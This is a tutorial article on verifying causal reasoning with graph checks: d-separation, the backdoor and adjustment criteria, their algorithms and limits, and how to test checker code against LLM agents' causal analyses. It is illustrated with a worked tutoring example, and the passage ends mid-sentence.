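# Verifying causal reasoning with graph checks: d-separation, the backdoor criterion and the limits of both

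## What a causal graph claims and what a program can check about it

A causal graph is a diagram in which points stand for variables and arrows for possible direct causes. Epidemiologists, economists and computer scientists use these graphs to work out whether data collected without an experiment can answer a question about cause and effect. Much of this work follows fixed rules, so a program can do it or check it. AI agents now do more and more of this work. These are language models that use tools such as a code interpreter to carry out a task in several steps.

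Suppose an education authority gives an agent the records of several thousand pupils and asks whether private tutoring raises exam scores. The agent makes five claims when it reports that each extra hour of tutoring per week raises the score by 0.8 points, after adjusting for the parents' education and for how often the family contacted the teachers before tutoring began.

| Part | What the agent is committed to | What a checker can hold it against |
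|---|---|---|
| Question | The effect on exam scores of changing tutoring hours | The question the authority asked |
| Graph | Parental education and family-teacher contacts each influence both tutoring and scores | Knowledge of schools and families, and to some extent data |
| Strategy | Hold parental education and contacts fixed | The graph, by fixed rules |
| Number | 0.8 points per hour | A second computation from the same data |
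| Conclusion | Tutoring raises scores | The number and the question |

The strategy here is an adjustment set, the variables that an analyst holds fixed while estimating an effect. The division into parts is the same for other strategies.

Software for human analysts has long used a similar division. *DoWhy* (Sharma and Kiciman, 2020) describes a Python library that separates modelling, identification, estimation and attempted refutation. The paper treats identification (showing that the data could yield the effect at all, given the graph) as a causal problem and estimation as a purely statistical one. For language models, *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues, 2026) uses six slots: the five above and a record of the derivation. Its program checks that record only for format and provenance.

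In practice, a causal analysis can get one part right and another wrong. In *CausalVerify* (Zhang, Parra and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote analysis code for 100 synthetic problems with known reference estimates. Of the 426 analyses that ran without error, 66 (15.5%) failed verification: 40 returned an estimate that was off by more than half the reference value, and 26 returned no usable estimate. That tolerance is generous, and tightening it to 10% raises the failure rate to 27.2%. In *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026), a leading model named the right general strategy in 81% of cases but got every detail of it right in only 38%. The problems in *CausalVerify* called for research designs other than an adjustment set read off a graph, so its percentages do not transfer to the tutoring claim, but a program should probably still check the parts of that claim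 separately.

### Arrows and missing arrows

Real data never include the true effect, so the tutoring example uses equations that fix the truth in advance. This lets anyone see which of the agent's steps go wrong. Besides tutoring and scores, the example includes parental education (A), the practice a pupil completes (M), tutoring fees (D), and contacts between family and teachers before tutoring (C). The parents' anxiety about school (U1) and the pupil's curiosity (U2) also matter, but neither has been measured.

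```
X = A + U1 + noise                  tutoring hours
C = U1 + U2 + noise                 family-teacher contacts
M = X + noise                       practice completed
D = X + noise                       tutoring fees
Y = 0.5X + 0.5M + A + U2 + noise    exam score
```

A, U1, U2 and the five noise terms are independent of one another, each with mean zero and variance 1. We assume they are normally distributed to keep the arithmetic exact. Every variable is measured from its average, so "minus one hour" means an hour less than usual. The graph has an arrow from each variable on the right-hand side of an equation to the variable on the left. Brackets mark unmeasured variables.

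```
       (U1) ------> C <------ (U2)
        |                      |
        v                      v
D <---- X --------> M -------> Y
       ^ |                    ^ ^
       | +--------------------+ |
       |                        |
       +----------- A ----------+
```

Anxious parents buy more tutoring and ring the teacher more often. Curious pupils give the teacher and the family more to talk about, and they also score higher. Tutoring raises scores both directly (the long arrow from X to Y) and through practice.

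X is a parent of M, and M is a child of X. The descendants of X are the variables that can be reached from X by following arrows forwards, here M, D and Y, and X is an ancestor of each of them. No variable is its own descendant, which is what "acyclic" means in the usual name for these diagrams, directed acyclic graph (DAG). The graph includes unmeasured variables because, as *Causal evidence in health decision making* explains, it describes the process behind the data, regardless of which variables were recorded. An alternative notation replaces U1 and U2 with two-headed arrows, X ↔ C and C ↔ Y, each of which stands for an unmeasured common cause. The result is an acyclic directed mixed graph (ADMG).

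Most of a causal graph's claims are in its missing arrows. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, calls a diagram's substantive assumptions negative causal assertions, which the missing links convey. The tutoring graph has eight variables, which make 28 pairs, and only ten arrows. The other 18 pairs have no arrow, and each missing arrow is a claim that somebody could dispute. For example, the missing arrow from U1 to Y means that parental anxiety affects the exam only through tutoring. The missing arrow from D to X means that fees do not influence how many hours a family buys, which a parent who cut back after a price rise would dispute.

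A missing arrow is a stronger assumption than a present one. It is safer to read a present arrow as permitting a dependence than as asserting an effect. Makhija (2026), in *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator*, separates the dependencies that a graph permits from those that the equations use, and allows arrows that no equation uses. Some texts read arrows more strongly. In *A causal framework for the drivers of animal social network structure*, an arrow from X to Y means that an intervention on X changes the distribution of Y. But even when the equations use every arrow, the total effect can be zero. If the coefficient of M in the last equation is changed from 0.5 to −0.5, the harm through practice exactly cancels the direct benefit of tutoring, and X has no total effect on Y even though the arrows are the same. A directed path from X to Y therefore leaves open whether X has an effect on Y,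 while the absence of any such path rules one out.

The graph also doesn't contain the coefficients. It shows that Y may respond to X, M, A and U2, but not how strongly or in what shape. A program that has only the graph therefore cannot determine that the effect is 1, but it can check whether some calculation on measured variables would give the effect, whatever the coefficients are.

### What holding a variable fixed does to a path

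A path is any chain of connected arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Some paths transmit association and others block it. An analyst can change which paths are blocked by conditioning on a variable, which means comparing only cases that share the same value of it. Adjustment means conditioning on a variable and then averaging the results over the groups defined by its values.

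In the chain A → X → M, parental education (A) and completed practice (M) have a correlation of 0.5, because educated parents buy more tutoring (X) and tutoring leads to practice. Among pupils with the same number of tutoring hours, the correlation is zero, because practice then varies only through its own noise.

The path M ← X → D is a fork, in which tutoring hours are a common cause of practice and fees. Practice and fees have a correlation of 0.75 although neither affects the other, and this correlation also vanishes among pupils with equal hours. Confounding is the mixture of causal and non-causal association that results when a fork connects the treatment (the variable whose effect is in question) with the outcome. Parental education confounds tutoring and scores through X ← A → Y. Holding A fixed removes the part of the association that comes from this fork.

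Conditioning has the opposite result in U1 → C ← U2, where C is a collider because both neighbouring arrows point into it. Parental anxiety and the child's curiosity are independent in the whole population, but their correlation is −0.5 among families with the same number of teacher contacts. If a family rings the school constantly and the child is incurious, anxious parents are the more likely explanation. Conditioning on C has created an association between two variables that don't influence each other and have no common cause.

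Whether a variable is a collider depends on the path. Tutoring is the middle variable in the chain A → X → M, but it is a collider on A → X ← U1, so comparing pupils with equal tutoring hours makes parental education and anxiety negatively correlated. Conditioning only on a descendant of the collider, such as fees, also opens the path, but the effect is weaker. The correlation between A and U1 is −1/3 among families who pay equal fees, compared with −1/2 among families with equal hours.

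These patterns explain why the agent's estimate of 0.8 is wrong. The path X ← U1 → C ← U2 → Y is blocked at C unless C is held fixed, and the agent opened it by holding C fixed. Among families with equal contacts and education, more tutoring suggests more anxious parents, which suggests a less curious child and so a lower score. This makes tutoring look worse than it is. Even with unlimited data from these equations, a regression of scores on hours, education and contacts gives exactly 0.8, while the true effect is 1. D-separation is the general rule for using such patterns to read independence off any graph, and the backdoor criterion applies it to adjustment sets.

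### Seeing and doing

"The true effect is 1" describes what would happen if someone changed tutoring hours. Data on pupils whose families chose their own hours don't directly measure this. In *The Effects of Interventions*, Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) distinguish conditioning, which narrows attention to the cases where a variable has some value, from intervening, which changes the system. They write P(Y | X = x) for the distribution of Y among individuals who happen to have X = x, and P(Y | do(X = x)) for its distribution if everyone had X set to x.

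In the example, seeing means observing that pupils with one more hour of tutoring score on average 4/3, or about 1.33, points higher. Tutoring causes one point of that difference. The remaining third of a point arises because pupils with an extra hour also have parents with, on average, a third of a unit more education, which itself raises scores.

To model an intervention on X, we replace the equation X = A + U1 + noise with X = x and keep all the other equations. Practice becomes x plus noise, and the score becomes 0.5x + 0.5x plus terms that are no longer related to x. Raising x by one therefore raises the average score by one, half directly and half through practice, which is the total effect. On the graph, the same operation deletes the arrows into X, here A → X and U1 → X, and keeps the arrows out of X. The two descriptions had always been treated as equivalent. Makhija has now made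 this precise with a proof, verified by the Lean proof checker, that replacing a variable's equation with a constant removes exactly the dependencies that deleting its incoming arrows removes. However, the graph is the same after do(X = 0) and do(X = 5), and only the equations show the value X was set to.

In this model, intervening on tutoring fees does not change scores, because do(D = d) deletes the arrow from X to D and no directed path leads from D to Y. Makhija proves the general result that an outcome depends only on interventions at its ancestors. Pupils whose families pay one unit more still score one point higher on average, so fees might look like a good stand-in for tutoring when estimating its effect.

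The operation also assumes that setting X has no side effects, as Pearl, Glymour and Jewell make explicit. In their example, a patient who must take a drug despite a religious objection may recover differently from one who was simply assigned it. Compulsory tutoring might likewise make some pupils dislike school. The equation for Y would then no longer hold, and the modeller would have to add the side effect to the graph before any check on it meant much.

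Most of these methods go back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who used directed graphs to represent independence assumptions in the 1980s and interpreted them causally in the 1990s. In his 1995 paper, he wrote "set" where later work uses "do", and he credited the idea of wiping out an equation to the economists Robert Strotz and Herman Wold, who proposed it in 1960.

### A verdict relative to a graph

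A deterministic check is a program that applies fixed rules and always returns the same verdict for the same graph and claim. A second language model used as a judge may change its verdict from one run to the next, and its reasons are more prose that someone has to assess. A graph check can give a reason as short as "the path X ← U1 → C ← U2 → Y is open, because the adjustment set contains C", which a reader can check against the diagram.

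Variable names also do not affect the output of such a program. When Vaidya and colleagues consistently renamed the variables in their problems, all 19,176 scores stayed the same. This means that a persuasive label cannot change the result, but also that the program cannot detect an absurd one. Repeatable results can still be wrong, since a faulty rule gives the same wrong answer every time, so Vaidya and colleagues also compared their graph routines with an independent implementation on random cases.

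The main limit of all these checks is that they can pass when the agent's graph is wrong. Suppose that in the agent's graph family-teacher contacts are a common cause, with arrows from C to X and from C to Y, and that U1 and U2 do not appear. The graph looks sensible, since contacts come before tutoring and attentive families might well both buy tutoring and help with homework. Relative to that graph, parental education and contacts form a valid adjustment set. A program that recomputes the estimate gets 0.8 again, and the conclusion follows from the number. Every check passes, yet the answer is wrong by a fifth. The same strategy fails when it is checked against the graph that the equations define. More records would not reveal the mistake, because data from these equations would not contradict any independence that the agent's graph implies among the measured variables.

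The program establishes that the reasoning is "valid relative to a graph", meaning that it is correct if the graph is. Pearl stated this restriction in 1995, writing that his purpose was to test whether a set of assumptions suffices for computing an effect, not to validate the assumptions. Vaidya and colleagues prove that their strictest certificate guarantees a correct decision on whether an effect exceeds a threshold, but their proof also assumes that the supplied graph is correct. It further assumes that the distribution of the data is correct and that every treatment level occurs in every group under comparison.

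What the check tests therefore depends on who drew the graph. If the education authority supplies it, the authority is responsible for the ten arrows and the eighteen gaps, and the check tests the agent's reasoning against a standard the agent did not choose. If the agent builds the graph from text or from its general knowledge, the same program tests only whether the agent's strategy is consistent with its own causal assumptions.

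## Checking claims of independence with d-separation

Much of an agent's reasoning about a causal problem consists of small claims of independence, such as "once we know a pupil's tutoring hours, also knowing the parents' education doesn't help us predict practice". D-separation is the rule for checking such claims against the graph. It extends the rules for chains, forks and colliders to paths of any length.

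Geiger, Verma and Pearl (1989, online 2013), in *d-Separation*, define it for three sets of variables, J, K and L, that share no members. L contains the variables that the analyst conditions on, and it may be empty. L blocks a path between J and K if either of these conditions holds:

- some non-collider on the path belongs to L;
- some collider on the path is outside L, and so are all its descendants.

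L d-separates the sets J and K if it blocks every path between them. If any path remains open, J and K are d-connected given L. A single blocking variable is enough to close a path of any length.

### Three claims checked by hand

Take first the claim that parental education (A) and family-teacher contacts (C) are independent. Six paths join them in the tutoring graph:

```
A → X ← U1 → C
A → X → Y ← U2 → C
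A → X → M → Y ← U2 → C
A → Y ← U2 → C
A → Y ← X ← U1 → C
A → Y ← M ← X ← U1 → C
```

The top path has a collider at X, and each of the other five has one at Y. Since L is empty, no collider is in L or has a descendant there, so all six paths are blocked and the claim is correct.

If L contains tutoring hours (X), the top path opens, because X is its collider and its only other intermediate variable, U1, is not in L. The other five paths are still blocked at Y, but one open path is enough to break d-separation. In the example's equations, education and contacts have a correlation of −0.25 among pupils with equal hours. Highly educated parents who buy only an average amount of tutoring are probably not very anxious, and calm parents ring the teacher less. Conditioning on fees (D) instead of hours gives a correlation of −0.17.

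Checking the claim that practice (M) is independent of both A and C given X doesn't require listing every path. M has only two neighbours, so every path from it begins with M ← X or M → Y. Tutoring hours (X) block any path that begins with M ← X, because X is a non-collider in L. If a path begins with M → Y and continues to another variable, the exam score (Y) is a collider on it, because no arrow leaves Y. Y blocks the path because it is outside L and has no descendants. X therefore separates M from every variable in the graph except Y.

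Suppose the agent now adds the exam score to L because it assumes that controlling for more variables is safer. This opens the path M → Y ← A. Practice and parental education are independent given hours alone, but they have a correlation of −1/6 given hours and score. A checker therefore has to test the exact set that the agent named, because the result for a larger or smaller set may differ.

### From the definition to a program

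The simplest program lists every path and tests each one. This works for eight variables, but the number of paths can grow exponentially even in a sparse graph. For example, a graph can be a chain of 30 diamonds. In each diamond, one variable influences two others, which both influence a fourth, and that fourth variable starts the next diamond. The graph has 91 variables and 120 arrows, but more than a billion paths run from one end to the other.

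Geiger and colleagues describe an alternative, due to Steffen Lauritzen and co-workers, that avoids paths altogether:

1. Delete every variable that is neither in J, K or L nor an ancestor of a variable in them.
2. Draw a line between any two remaining variables that share a child, if that child is in L or has a descendant in L.
3. Turn all arrows into plain lines.
4. Delete L. If no chain of lines now joins J to K, L separates them.

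The result is called the moral graph, because step 2 "marries" parents that share a child. To test A and C given X, step 1 leaves A, C, X, U1 and U2. Step 2 joins A to U1, since they share the child X. After X is removed, the chain A – U1 – C remains, so A and C are connected. With an empty L, step 2 adds nothing and A has no lines.

The added lines make this method slow in the worst case. A variable with 999 parents has 999 incoming arrows, but its parents form 498,501 pairs. Geiger and colleagues therefore use a search that stays on the original arrows, and they prove that its running time grows only in proportion to the number of arrows. Shachter (1998) restated the idea in *Bayes-Ball* as a ball that bounces around the graph. Whether the ball can pass through a variable depends only on whether the variable is in L and whether the ball came from a parent or a child.

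```
separated(J, K, L):
    queue = (v, from child) for every v in J
    seen  = empty set
    while queue is not empty:
        take (v, side) from queue
        if (v, side) is in seen: skip it
        add (v, side) to seen
        if v is in K: return FALSE
        if v is not in L:
            add (c, from parent) for every child c of v
            if side is "from child":
                add (p, from child) for every parent p of v
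        else if side is "from parent":
            add (p, from child) for every parent p of v
    return TRUE
```

The program handles each variable at most twice, once from each side, so its running time is linear. It can follow routes with loops, which the definition does not mention, but this does not change the result. Geiger and colleagues prove that whenever an open route with a loop exists, an open path without one exists too.

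For A and C with an empty L, the ball goes from A down to X and Y, then on to M and D, and stops there. It can't go from X up to U1, because a ball that arrives from a parent bounces back up only from a variable in L. If X is in L, the ball bounces up to U1 and then goes down to C, so the program returns FALSE.

The pseudocode handles descendants of colliders without a separate line for them. If L contains only fees, the ball moves down from X to D, bounces back to X, now arriving from a child, and continues up to U1. If the program also records where each visit came from, it can print this route so that the agent or its supervisor can see the reason for the verdict.

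### What the verdict guarantees

The theorem behind d-separation applies to every distribution that fits the graph. A distribution fits if it is the product of each variable's distribution given its parents. Equations like those in the tutoring example, with independent noise terms, always produce such a distribution, whatever their coefficients or shape.

If L separates J from K, then J and K are independent given L in all of these distributions. Verma and Pearl (1988, online 2013) prove this result, called soundness, in *Causal Networks* from four elementary properties of conditional independence. A small example shows how such a proof works. Contacts (C) depend only on U1, U2 and noise, so C is independent of A given U1 and U2. A is also independent of U1 and U2 together. By contraction, these two statements imply that A is independent of C, U1 and U2 jointly. By decomposition, A is then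 independent of C alone, which the graph search also shows without any algebra.

Connection guarantees less than separation does. In *On the Logic of Causal Models*, Geiger and Pearl (1988, online 2013) prove that if L fails to d-separate J from K, then J and K are dependent given L in at least one distribution that fits the graph. They also show that for every graph there is at least one distribution with exactly the independences that d-separation finds. This result, called completeness, means that no rule based only on the graph can do better. The distribution at hand may still have extra independences.

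In the tutoring example, the harm through practice exactly cancels the direct benefit if the coefficient of practice in the score equation is −0.5. Hours and scores are then independent among pupils whose parents have the same education, although two open paths, X → Y and X → M → Y, connect them.

A distribution without such coincidences is faithful to the graph. Meek (1995, online 2013), in *Strong Completeness and Faithfulness in Bayesian Networks*, shows that almost all distributions are faithful, both for discrete variables and for normally distributed ones with linear equations. To see why in the example, let a be the direct coefficient, b the coefficient of practice on scores, and c the coefficient of hours on practice. The independence requires a + bc = 0. The solutions form a surface in the three-dimensional space of coefficients. Because a surface has no volume, coefficients drawn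 at random from a smooth distribution have zero probability of satisfying the equation.

This is only partly reassuring because, as Meek himself points out, the trouble with real data comes from near violations of faithfulness. If the coefficient of practice is −0.4, the distribution is faithful, but the correlation between hours and scores given education is only about 0.1. In a sample of 200 pupils, a standard test at the 5% level would miss this correlation roughly three times in four. The argument also assumes that nobody has tuned the coefficients. A good thermostat is designed to make the heating cancel the influence of the weather, so indoor temperature can be almost unrelated to outdoor temperature even though the weather affects the house.

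Faithfulness can also fail without cancelling paths. In an example from Shachter, someone flips two fair coins and wins a prize if they match. Each coin has an arrow to the prize, but seeing only one coin doesn't change the probability of winning, even though the two together determine the outcome. An agent that tested the coins one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

"Connected" therefore doesn't mean "strongly associated", although agents and people easily read it that way. Practice and fees are connected with a correlation of 0.75, practice and contacts are connected with a correlation of 0.29, and the cancelling example has two open paths but no association. The program returns the same answer for all three. Even good documentation can mislead readers about this, so a checker has to word its verdicts carefully. The d-separation page for NetworkX, a widely used Python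 library for graphs, states that "d-connection implies dependence", which omits the "almost always" in the theorem.

| Agent's claim | If L separates the variables | If L leaves them connected |
|---|---|---|
| Independent given L | Valid relative to the graph | Not implied by the graph, though it could hold by coincidence |
| Dependent given L | Contradicts the graph | True for almost all coefficients; certain only with faithfulness or other evidence |
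| Strongly dependent given L | Contradicts the graph | Beyond what a graph check can decide |

### Graphs with two-headed arrows

Agents often leave out unmeasured variables and draw a mixed graph. In the tutoring example, this graph has X ↔ C and C ↔ Y in place of U1 and U2. The rule for mixed graphs is m-separation, which is worded the same as d-separation except that a collider is any variable on a path where two arrowheads meet, including those at either end of a two-headed arrow.

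On the path A → X ↔ C, arrowheads meet at X, so the path is blocked unless the analyst conditions on X or one of its descendants. On X ↔ C ↔ Y, arrowheads meet at C, so the agent opened this path when it adjusted for contacts. Both answers must match those from the full graph, because the two-headed arrows stand for the unmeasured causes in that graph.

A program written for ordinary causal graphs can therefore test a mixed graph if it first replaces every two-headed arrow with a new variable that has an arrow to each end, and never puts the new variables in L. Dropping the two-headed arrows instead doesn't work, because contacts lose all their connections, and A and C falsely appear independent given X. Writing X ↔ C as a pair of opposite arrows doesn't work either, because it creates a cycle. *Separators and Adjustment Sets in Causal Graphs* (van der Zander, Liśkiewicz and Textor, 2018)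 gives linear-time algorithms for testing and finding m-separators in ancestral graphs, a class of mixed graphs, without replacing the two-headed arrows. CIfly's *Finding minimal d-separators* explains how to use the software to find small separating sets in ADMGs.

### Libraries for separation queries

NetworkX provides this search, so few people need to write it themselves. For the tutoring graph, `is_d_separator(G, {"A"}, {"C"}, {"X"})` returns `False`. The function raises an error if the graph has a cycle, the three sets overlap or a variable is not in the graph. A checker should pass these errors on, because they mean the agent's claim was malformed rather than wrong.

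Another function, `find_minimal_d_separator`, finds a separating set from which no variable can be removed without losing the separation. Its `restricted` argument limits the choice to measured variables. It returns X for practice and contacts, but `None` for contacts and scores. No arrow joins contacts and scores, but they share an unmeasured cause, U2, and no other variable can block the path through it.

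Function names change, so a language model that writes the call from memory may get the name wrong. NetworkX formerly named its test `d_separated`, but the current module no longer lists that name. DAGitty, a web tool and R package for causal graphs, has a function called `dseparated`. The Python library pgmpy has offered `is_dconnected`, which returns `True` when the variables are d-connected rather than d-separated. A checker that switches from a d-separation test to `is_dconnected` without reversing the answer will approve only the false claims.

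### Who checks the checker

A graph check is unreliable if its code is wrong, and experts make mistakes with these algorithms. Shachter's paper corrects an error in an algorithm that Geiger published in 1990 for the related task of finding which probabilities a calculation requires.

Reading the code is a weak safeguard, as one line in the current NetworkX source shows. The line builds the set of variables at which the search may turn back up through a collider. From the definition, one would expect this set to be the ancestors of L, but the code uses L itself, J, and the ancestors of J. The verdicts are correct even though this looks like a bug. If a collider has a descendant in L, the search falls to that descendant and bounces back, as the ball did from fees. Including the ancestors of J does no harm either. If such an ancestor has a directed path to J that avoids L, its parents are connected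 to J anyway. If every directed path from it to J runs through L, the ancestor has a descendant in L and is an open collider. Few reviewers would work this out, and one in a hurry might "fix" the line and introduce an error.

Running tests is more reliable. caugi (2026), an R package for causal graphs, includes test cases copied from NetworkX to verify its implementation. But copied cases cover only the situations that somebody thought of. A stronger method is to generate random cases and compare the results of two independent implementations, as Vaidya and colleagues did for their graph routines. The slow program that lists all paths is ideal for checking the fast search because it follows the definition almost word for word.

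For small graphs, the comparison can be exhaustive. Five labelled variables can form 29,281 different acyclic graphs. Each has ten pairs of variables and eight possible conditioning sets per pair, which makes about 2.3 million questions, few enough for an ordinary computer. Testing single pairs is enough, because L separates two sets exactly when it separates every member of one from every member of the other. Random comparisons can then cover larger graphs. If the two programs disagree, at least one is wrong, but they may agree and still share a mistake, especially when the same person or language model wrote both from the same misreading of the definition.

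In *Causality and Semantic Separation*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) confirmed that d-separation matches a second definition, which traces how a change to one variable spreads to others and involves no probabilities. They checked the proof in Rocq, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical proof. They modelled the second definition on noninterference, a computer security property that a program has if changes to its secret inputs can never alter its public outputs.

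In their version, each variable is a function of its parents and of a private noise term. Someone changes one variable, u, and watches another, v, while the variables in L must end up with their original values. The definition permits only certain changes:

1. Give u a new value by altering the noise terms of u and of those ancestors that can reach it without passing through L.
2. If this disturbs variables in L, restore them by further changes to noise terms. For each variable in L, the terms that count are its own and those of the ancestors that can reach it without passing through L. A repair may alter these terms only if the step before altered at least one of them.
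3. If the repair disturbs other variables in L, repair those under the same rule, until u has its new value and all of L is back where it started.

The variables u and v are semantically separated if no such sequence ever changes v, whatever the functions and starting values.

In the tutoring example, let u be parental education and v be contacts. If L is empty, raising education by one unit raises tutoring and scores but doesn't change contacts, so education and contacts are separated. If L contains tutoring hours, the same rise in education increases hours by one, and another change must bring them back down. One permitted change is to lower parental anxiety by one unit. This returns hours to their old value but also lowers contacts by one, so education and contacts aren't separated given hours. The definition of d-separation stipulates this odd behaviour of colliders, but here it follows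 from the need to keep a variable fixed.

Zhang and colleagues prove that two variables are semantically separated given L exactly when L d-separates them. To show that an open path always lets a change through, they construct functions that copy a value along the path. At each collider, the function yields the required value only if the collider's two neighbours on the path agree. Any change at one end then forces the same change at the other.

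This theorem derives the separation from how each variable responds to its parents, whereas the older one starts from distributions that already fit the graph. It therefore applies even to systems without any randomness. It also suggests an experiment for cases where the graph separates u from v with nothing held fixed. If an intervention that acts only on u and its ancestors changes v, the graph is wrong. Keeping an intervention that narrow is hard in practice, and Zhang and colleagues leave this problem outside their framework. The framework also doesn't include statistics yet, so the result doesn't help with noisy samples.

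The proof shows that the rule is correct, but it does not cover the Python or R function that a checker calls either. Without the comparison tests, a mistake in that code would go unnoticed.

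## Checking an adjustment set with the backdoor criterion

D-separation settles claims about independence, but the agent in the tutoring example made a claim about an effect. It held parental education (A) and family-teacher contacts (C) fixed and reported the remaining slope as the effect of tutoring. Pearl's backdoor criterion links the two kinds of claim. A set Z is a valid adjustment set for the effect of X on Y if it meets two conditions:

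- Z contains no descendant of X;
- Z blocks every backdoor path, meaning every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X.

The effect then follows from the adjustment formula:

```
P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)
```

The formula weights each group of pupils with equal values of Z by P(z), the group's share of the whole population. An ordinary comparison of pupils by hours instead weights each group by P(z | x), its share of the pupils who chose x hours. With Z = {A}, switching to P(z) lowers the slope from the observed 1.33 to the true 1, because average parental education no longer rises with hours.

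Vaidya and colleagues set out the proof in three steps, and each condition does its work in one of them:

1. Split the result of the intervention by group: P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x)).
2. Z contains no descendants of X, so changing X leaves the groups as they were, and P(z | do(x)) = P(z).
3. Z blocks every backdoor path, so within a group it makes no difference whether pupils chose x hours or somebody assigned them, and P(y | do(x), z) = P(y | x, z).

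The formula also requires positivity, the condition that every treatment level occurs in every group. Without it, some of the terms P(y | x, z) are undefined.

### The criterion as a program

A checker needs only a list of descendants, one deletion and one separation test.

```
backdoor_valid(G, X, Y, Z):
    if Z contains X, Y or a descendant of X: return FALSE
    H = G without the arrows that leave X
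    return separated({X}, {Y}, Z) in H
```

After the deletion, every remaining path from X begins with an arrow into X, so the separation test checks only backdoor paths. In a mixed graph, the two-headed arrow X ↔ C has to stay, because it stands for an unmeasured cause with an arrow into X.

Excluding the treatment X from the adjustment set Z prevents an error that occurs in practice. Vaidya and colleagues audited solutions that had passed all of their ordinary checks but gave the wrong answer, and in six of them the language model had included X in Z. Code that sets X = 1 in one case and X = 0 in another, and then fills in the values of Z, can overwrite both treatment values with the same number. It then reports an effect of zero.

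For the tutoring graph, where the true effect is 1, the program gives these verdicts:

| Set | Slope on X | What the set does | Backdoor test |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.33 | leaves X ← A → Y open | reject |
| {A} | 1.00 | blocks that path | accept |
| {A, C} | 0.80 | opens X ← U1 → C ← U2 → Y | reject |
| {A, M} | 0.50 | blocks X → M → Y, part of the effect | reject |
| {A, D} | 1.00 | adds a harmless descendant of X | reject |

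A regression of scores on hours and the adjustment set would give these slopes with unlimited data. Because the equations are linear, the slopes equal the answers from the adjustment formula.

The 0.80 comes from a short calculation. Among pupils whose parents have the same education, hours vary only through H = U1 + noise, which has variance 2. Contacts (C) have variance 3 and a covariance of 1 with H. The score equals hours plus curiosity (U2) plus terms unrelated to hours or contacts, so the slope on hours is 1 plus whatever hours contribute to the prediction of U2. The best prediction bH + cC leaves an error that is uncorrelated with both H and C:

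```
with H:   0 - 2b -  c = 0
with C:   1 -  b - 3c = 0
          b = -0.2,  c = 0.4
```

At equal contacts, an extra hour therefore predicts 0.2 units less curiosity, and the slope is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

For {A, M}, the regression recovers the score equation, in which hours have a coefficient of 0.5. Pupils with given hours, education and practice score 0.5x + 0.5m + a on average. If an intervention set hours to x, average practice would rise to x, and the first two terms would add up to x. The adjustment formula instead keeps average practice at its population value of zero, as if tutoring did not affect practice, so it gives only half the effect.

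### A checker without the descendant rule

The rule against descendants is easy to forget, but it is needed because {A, M} passes the separation test. Once the arrows leaving X are removed, practice has no connection to hours, and parental education blocks the one open path. Of the 16 subsets of A, C, M and D, four pass the separation test alone: {A}, {A, D}, {A, M} and {A, M, D}. Adjusting for either of the two that contain M gives half the true effect.

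At least one published benchmark contains this mistake. Vaidya and colleagues report that the grader released with GeneralCI, a 2025 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, does not enforce the no-descendants condition, so they graded the proposed sets with their own strict test. *Do LLMs Have the Generalization Ability in Conducting Causal Inference?* (2024), which appears to be an earlier version of the benchmark paper, lists backdoor adjustment as one of its four tasks. Vaidya and colleagues describe the fault in a single sentence and do not count the answers it affected, so their report does not show how much it distorted the scores.

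The main text of Vaidya and colleagues' paper defines the strategy check in their selection program as the separation test, and excludes descendants only for the strictest certificate. The supplement also lists the exclusion for tasks whose answer is one valid set, but a programmer who worked from the main text alone could leave it out and rebuild the faulty grader.

A descendant of the treatment can also bias the estimate without lying on a path from treatment to outcome. The separation test accepts the adjustment set in both of the following examples. If pupils keep a rough log of their practice, equal to true practice plus noise of variance 1, adjusting for A and the log gives a slope of 0.75, because this holds practice only partly fixed. If the school instead awards prize points equal to the exam score plus noise of the same variance, adjusting for A and the points gives a slope of about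 0.31, because among pupils with equal points, those with more tutoring tend to have less of the other things that raise scores.

*Formal Verification of the Backdoor Adjustment Formula* (Artemova, 2026) discusses a survey that asked whether exposure to alcohol advertising predicted how much 17- to 21-year-olds in Leicester drank. The regression controlled for their friends' attitudes to alcohol, among other things, and found no substantial effect of advertising. In Artemova's graph of the study, advertising influences how the friends behave, for instance where they agree to meet, and this in turn influences drinking. If so, the regression removed part of the effect it was meant to measure. But the arrow from advertising to the friends' behaviour is her conjecture. If friends who drink take each other to places full of advertisements, the arrow points the other way, and omitting the friends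 from the regression would leave the estimate confounded.

### A valid set that the backdoor test rejects

The backdoor test makes the opposite mistake with {A, D}, rejecting a set that gives exactly the right slope. It rejects the set because fees are a descendant of tutoring hours. But among pupils with equal education and equal fees, those with more hours pay less per hour, and this price difference has nothing to do with their scores.

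Shpitser, VanderWeele and Robins (2010, online 2012), in *On the Validity of Covariate Adjustment for Estimating Causal Effects*, replace the ban on all descendants with a narrower one. For a single treatment, their adjustment criterion requires that:

- Z contains no variable that lies on a directed path from X to Y, other than X itself, and no descendant of such a variable;
- Z blocks every path between X and Y that is not a directed path from X to Y.

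In the tutoring graph, the first condition rules out practice, scores, and anything that depends on them, such as the practice log and the prize points. It allows fees, which depend on neither. When several variables are treated at once, this condition takes more care to apply, because one treatment may lie on a directed path from another.

Van der Zander, Liśkiewicz and Textor showed that this criterion also reduces to a deletion and a separation test. The program deletes fewer arrows than the backdoor test does:

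```
adjustment_valid(G, X, Y, Z):
    W = variables other than X on directed paths from X to Y
    if Z contains X, Y, a member of W or a descendant of one: return FALSE
    H = G without the arrows from X into W
    return separated({X}, {Y}, Z) in H
```

Here W contains M and Y, so the program deletes X → M and X → Y but keeps X → D. Given {A, D}, no open path connects hours to scores, so the program accepts the set.

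The backdoor criterion can reject a valid adjustment set. Shpitser and colleagues describe a study of a drug in patients with a chronic exposure such as alcohol abuse, where it is unknown whether the drug or the drinking came first. If the drinking came first, it may affect both the use of the drug and the outcome, so the analyst has to adjust for it. If it came later, it is a descendant of the treatment, but the outcome is measured too soon for the drinking to have affected it. Adjusting for alcohol is valid in both cases but satisfies the backdoor criterion only in the first, so an agent relying on that criterion would wrongly conclude that it had to establish the order of events before proceeding.

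The adjustment criterion is complete for adjustment. If a set fails it, Shpitser and colleagues prove that in at least one model with the same graph the formula gives a wrong answer. They construct such models for the two ways of failing:

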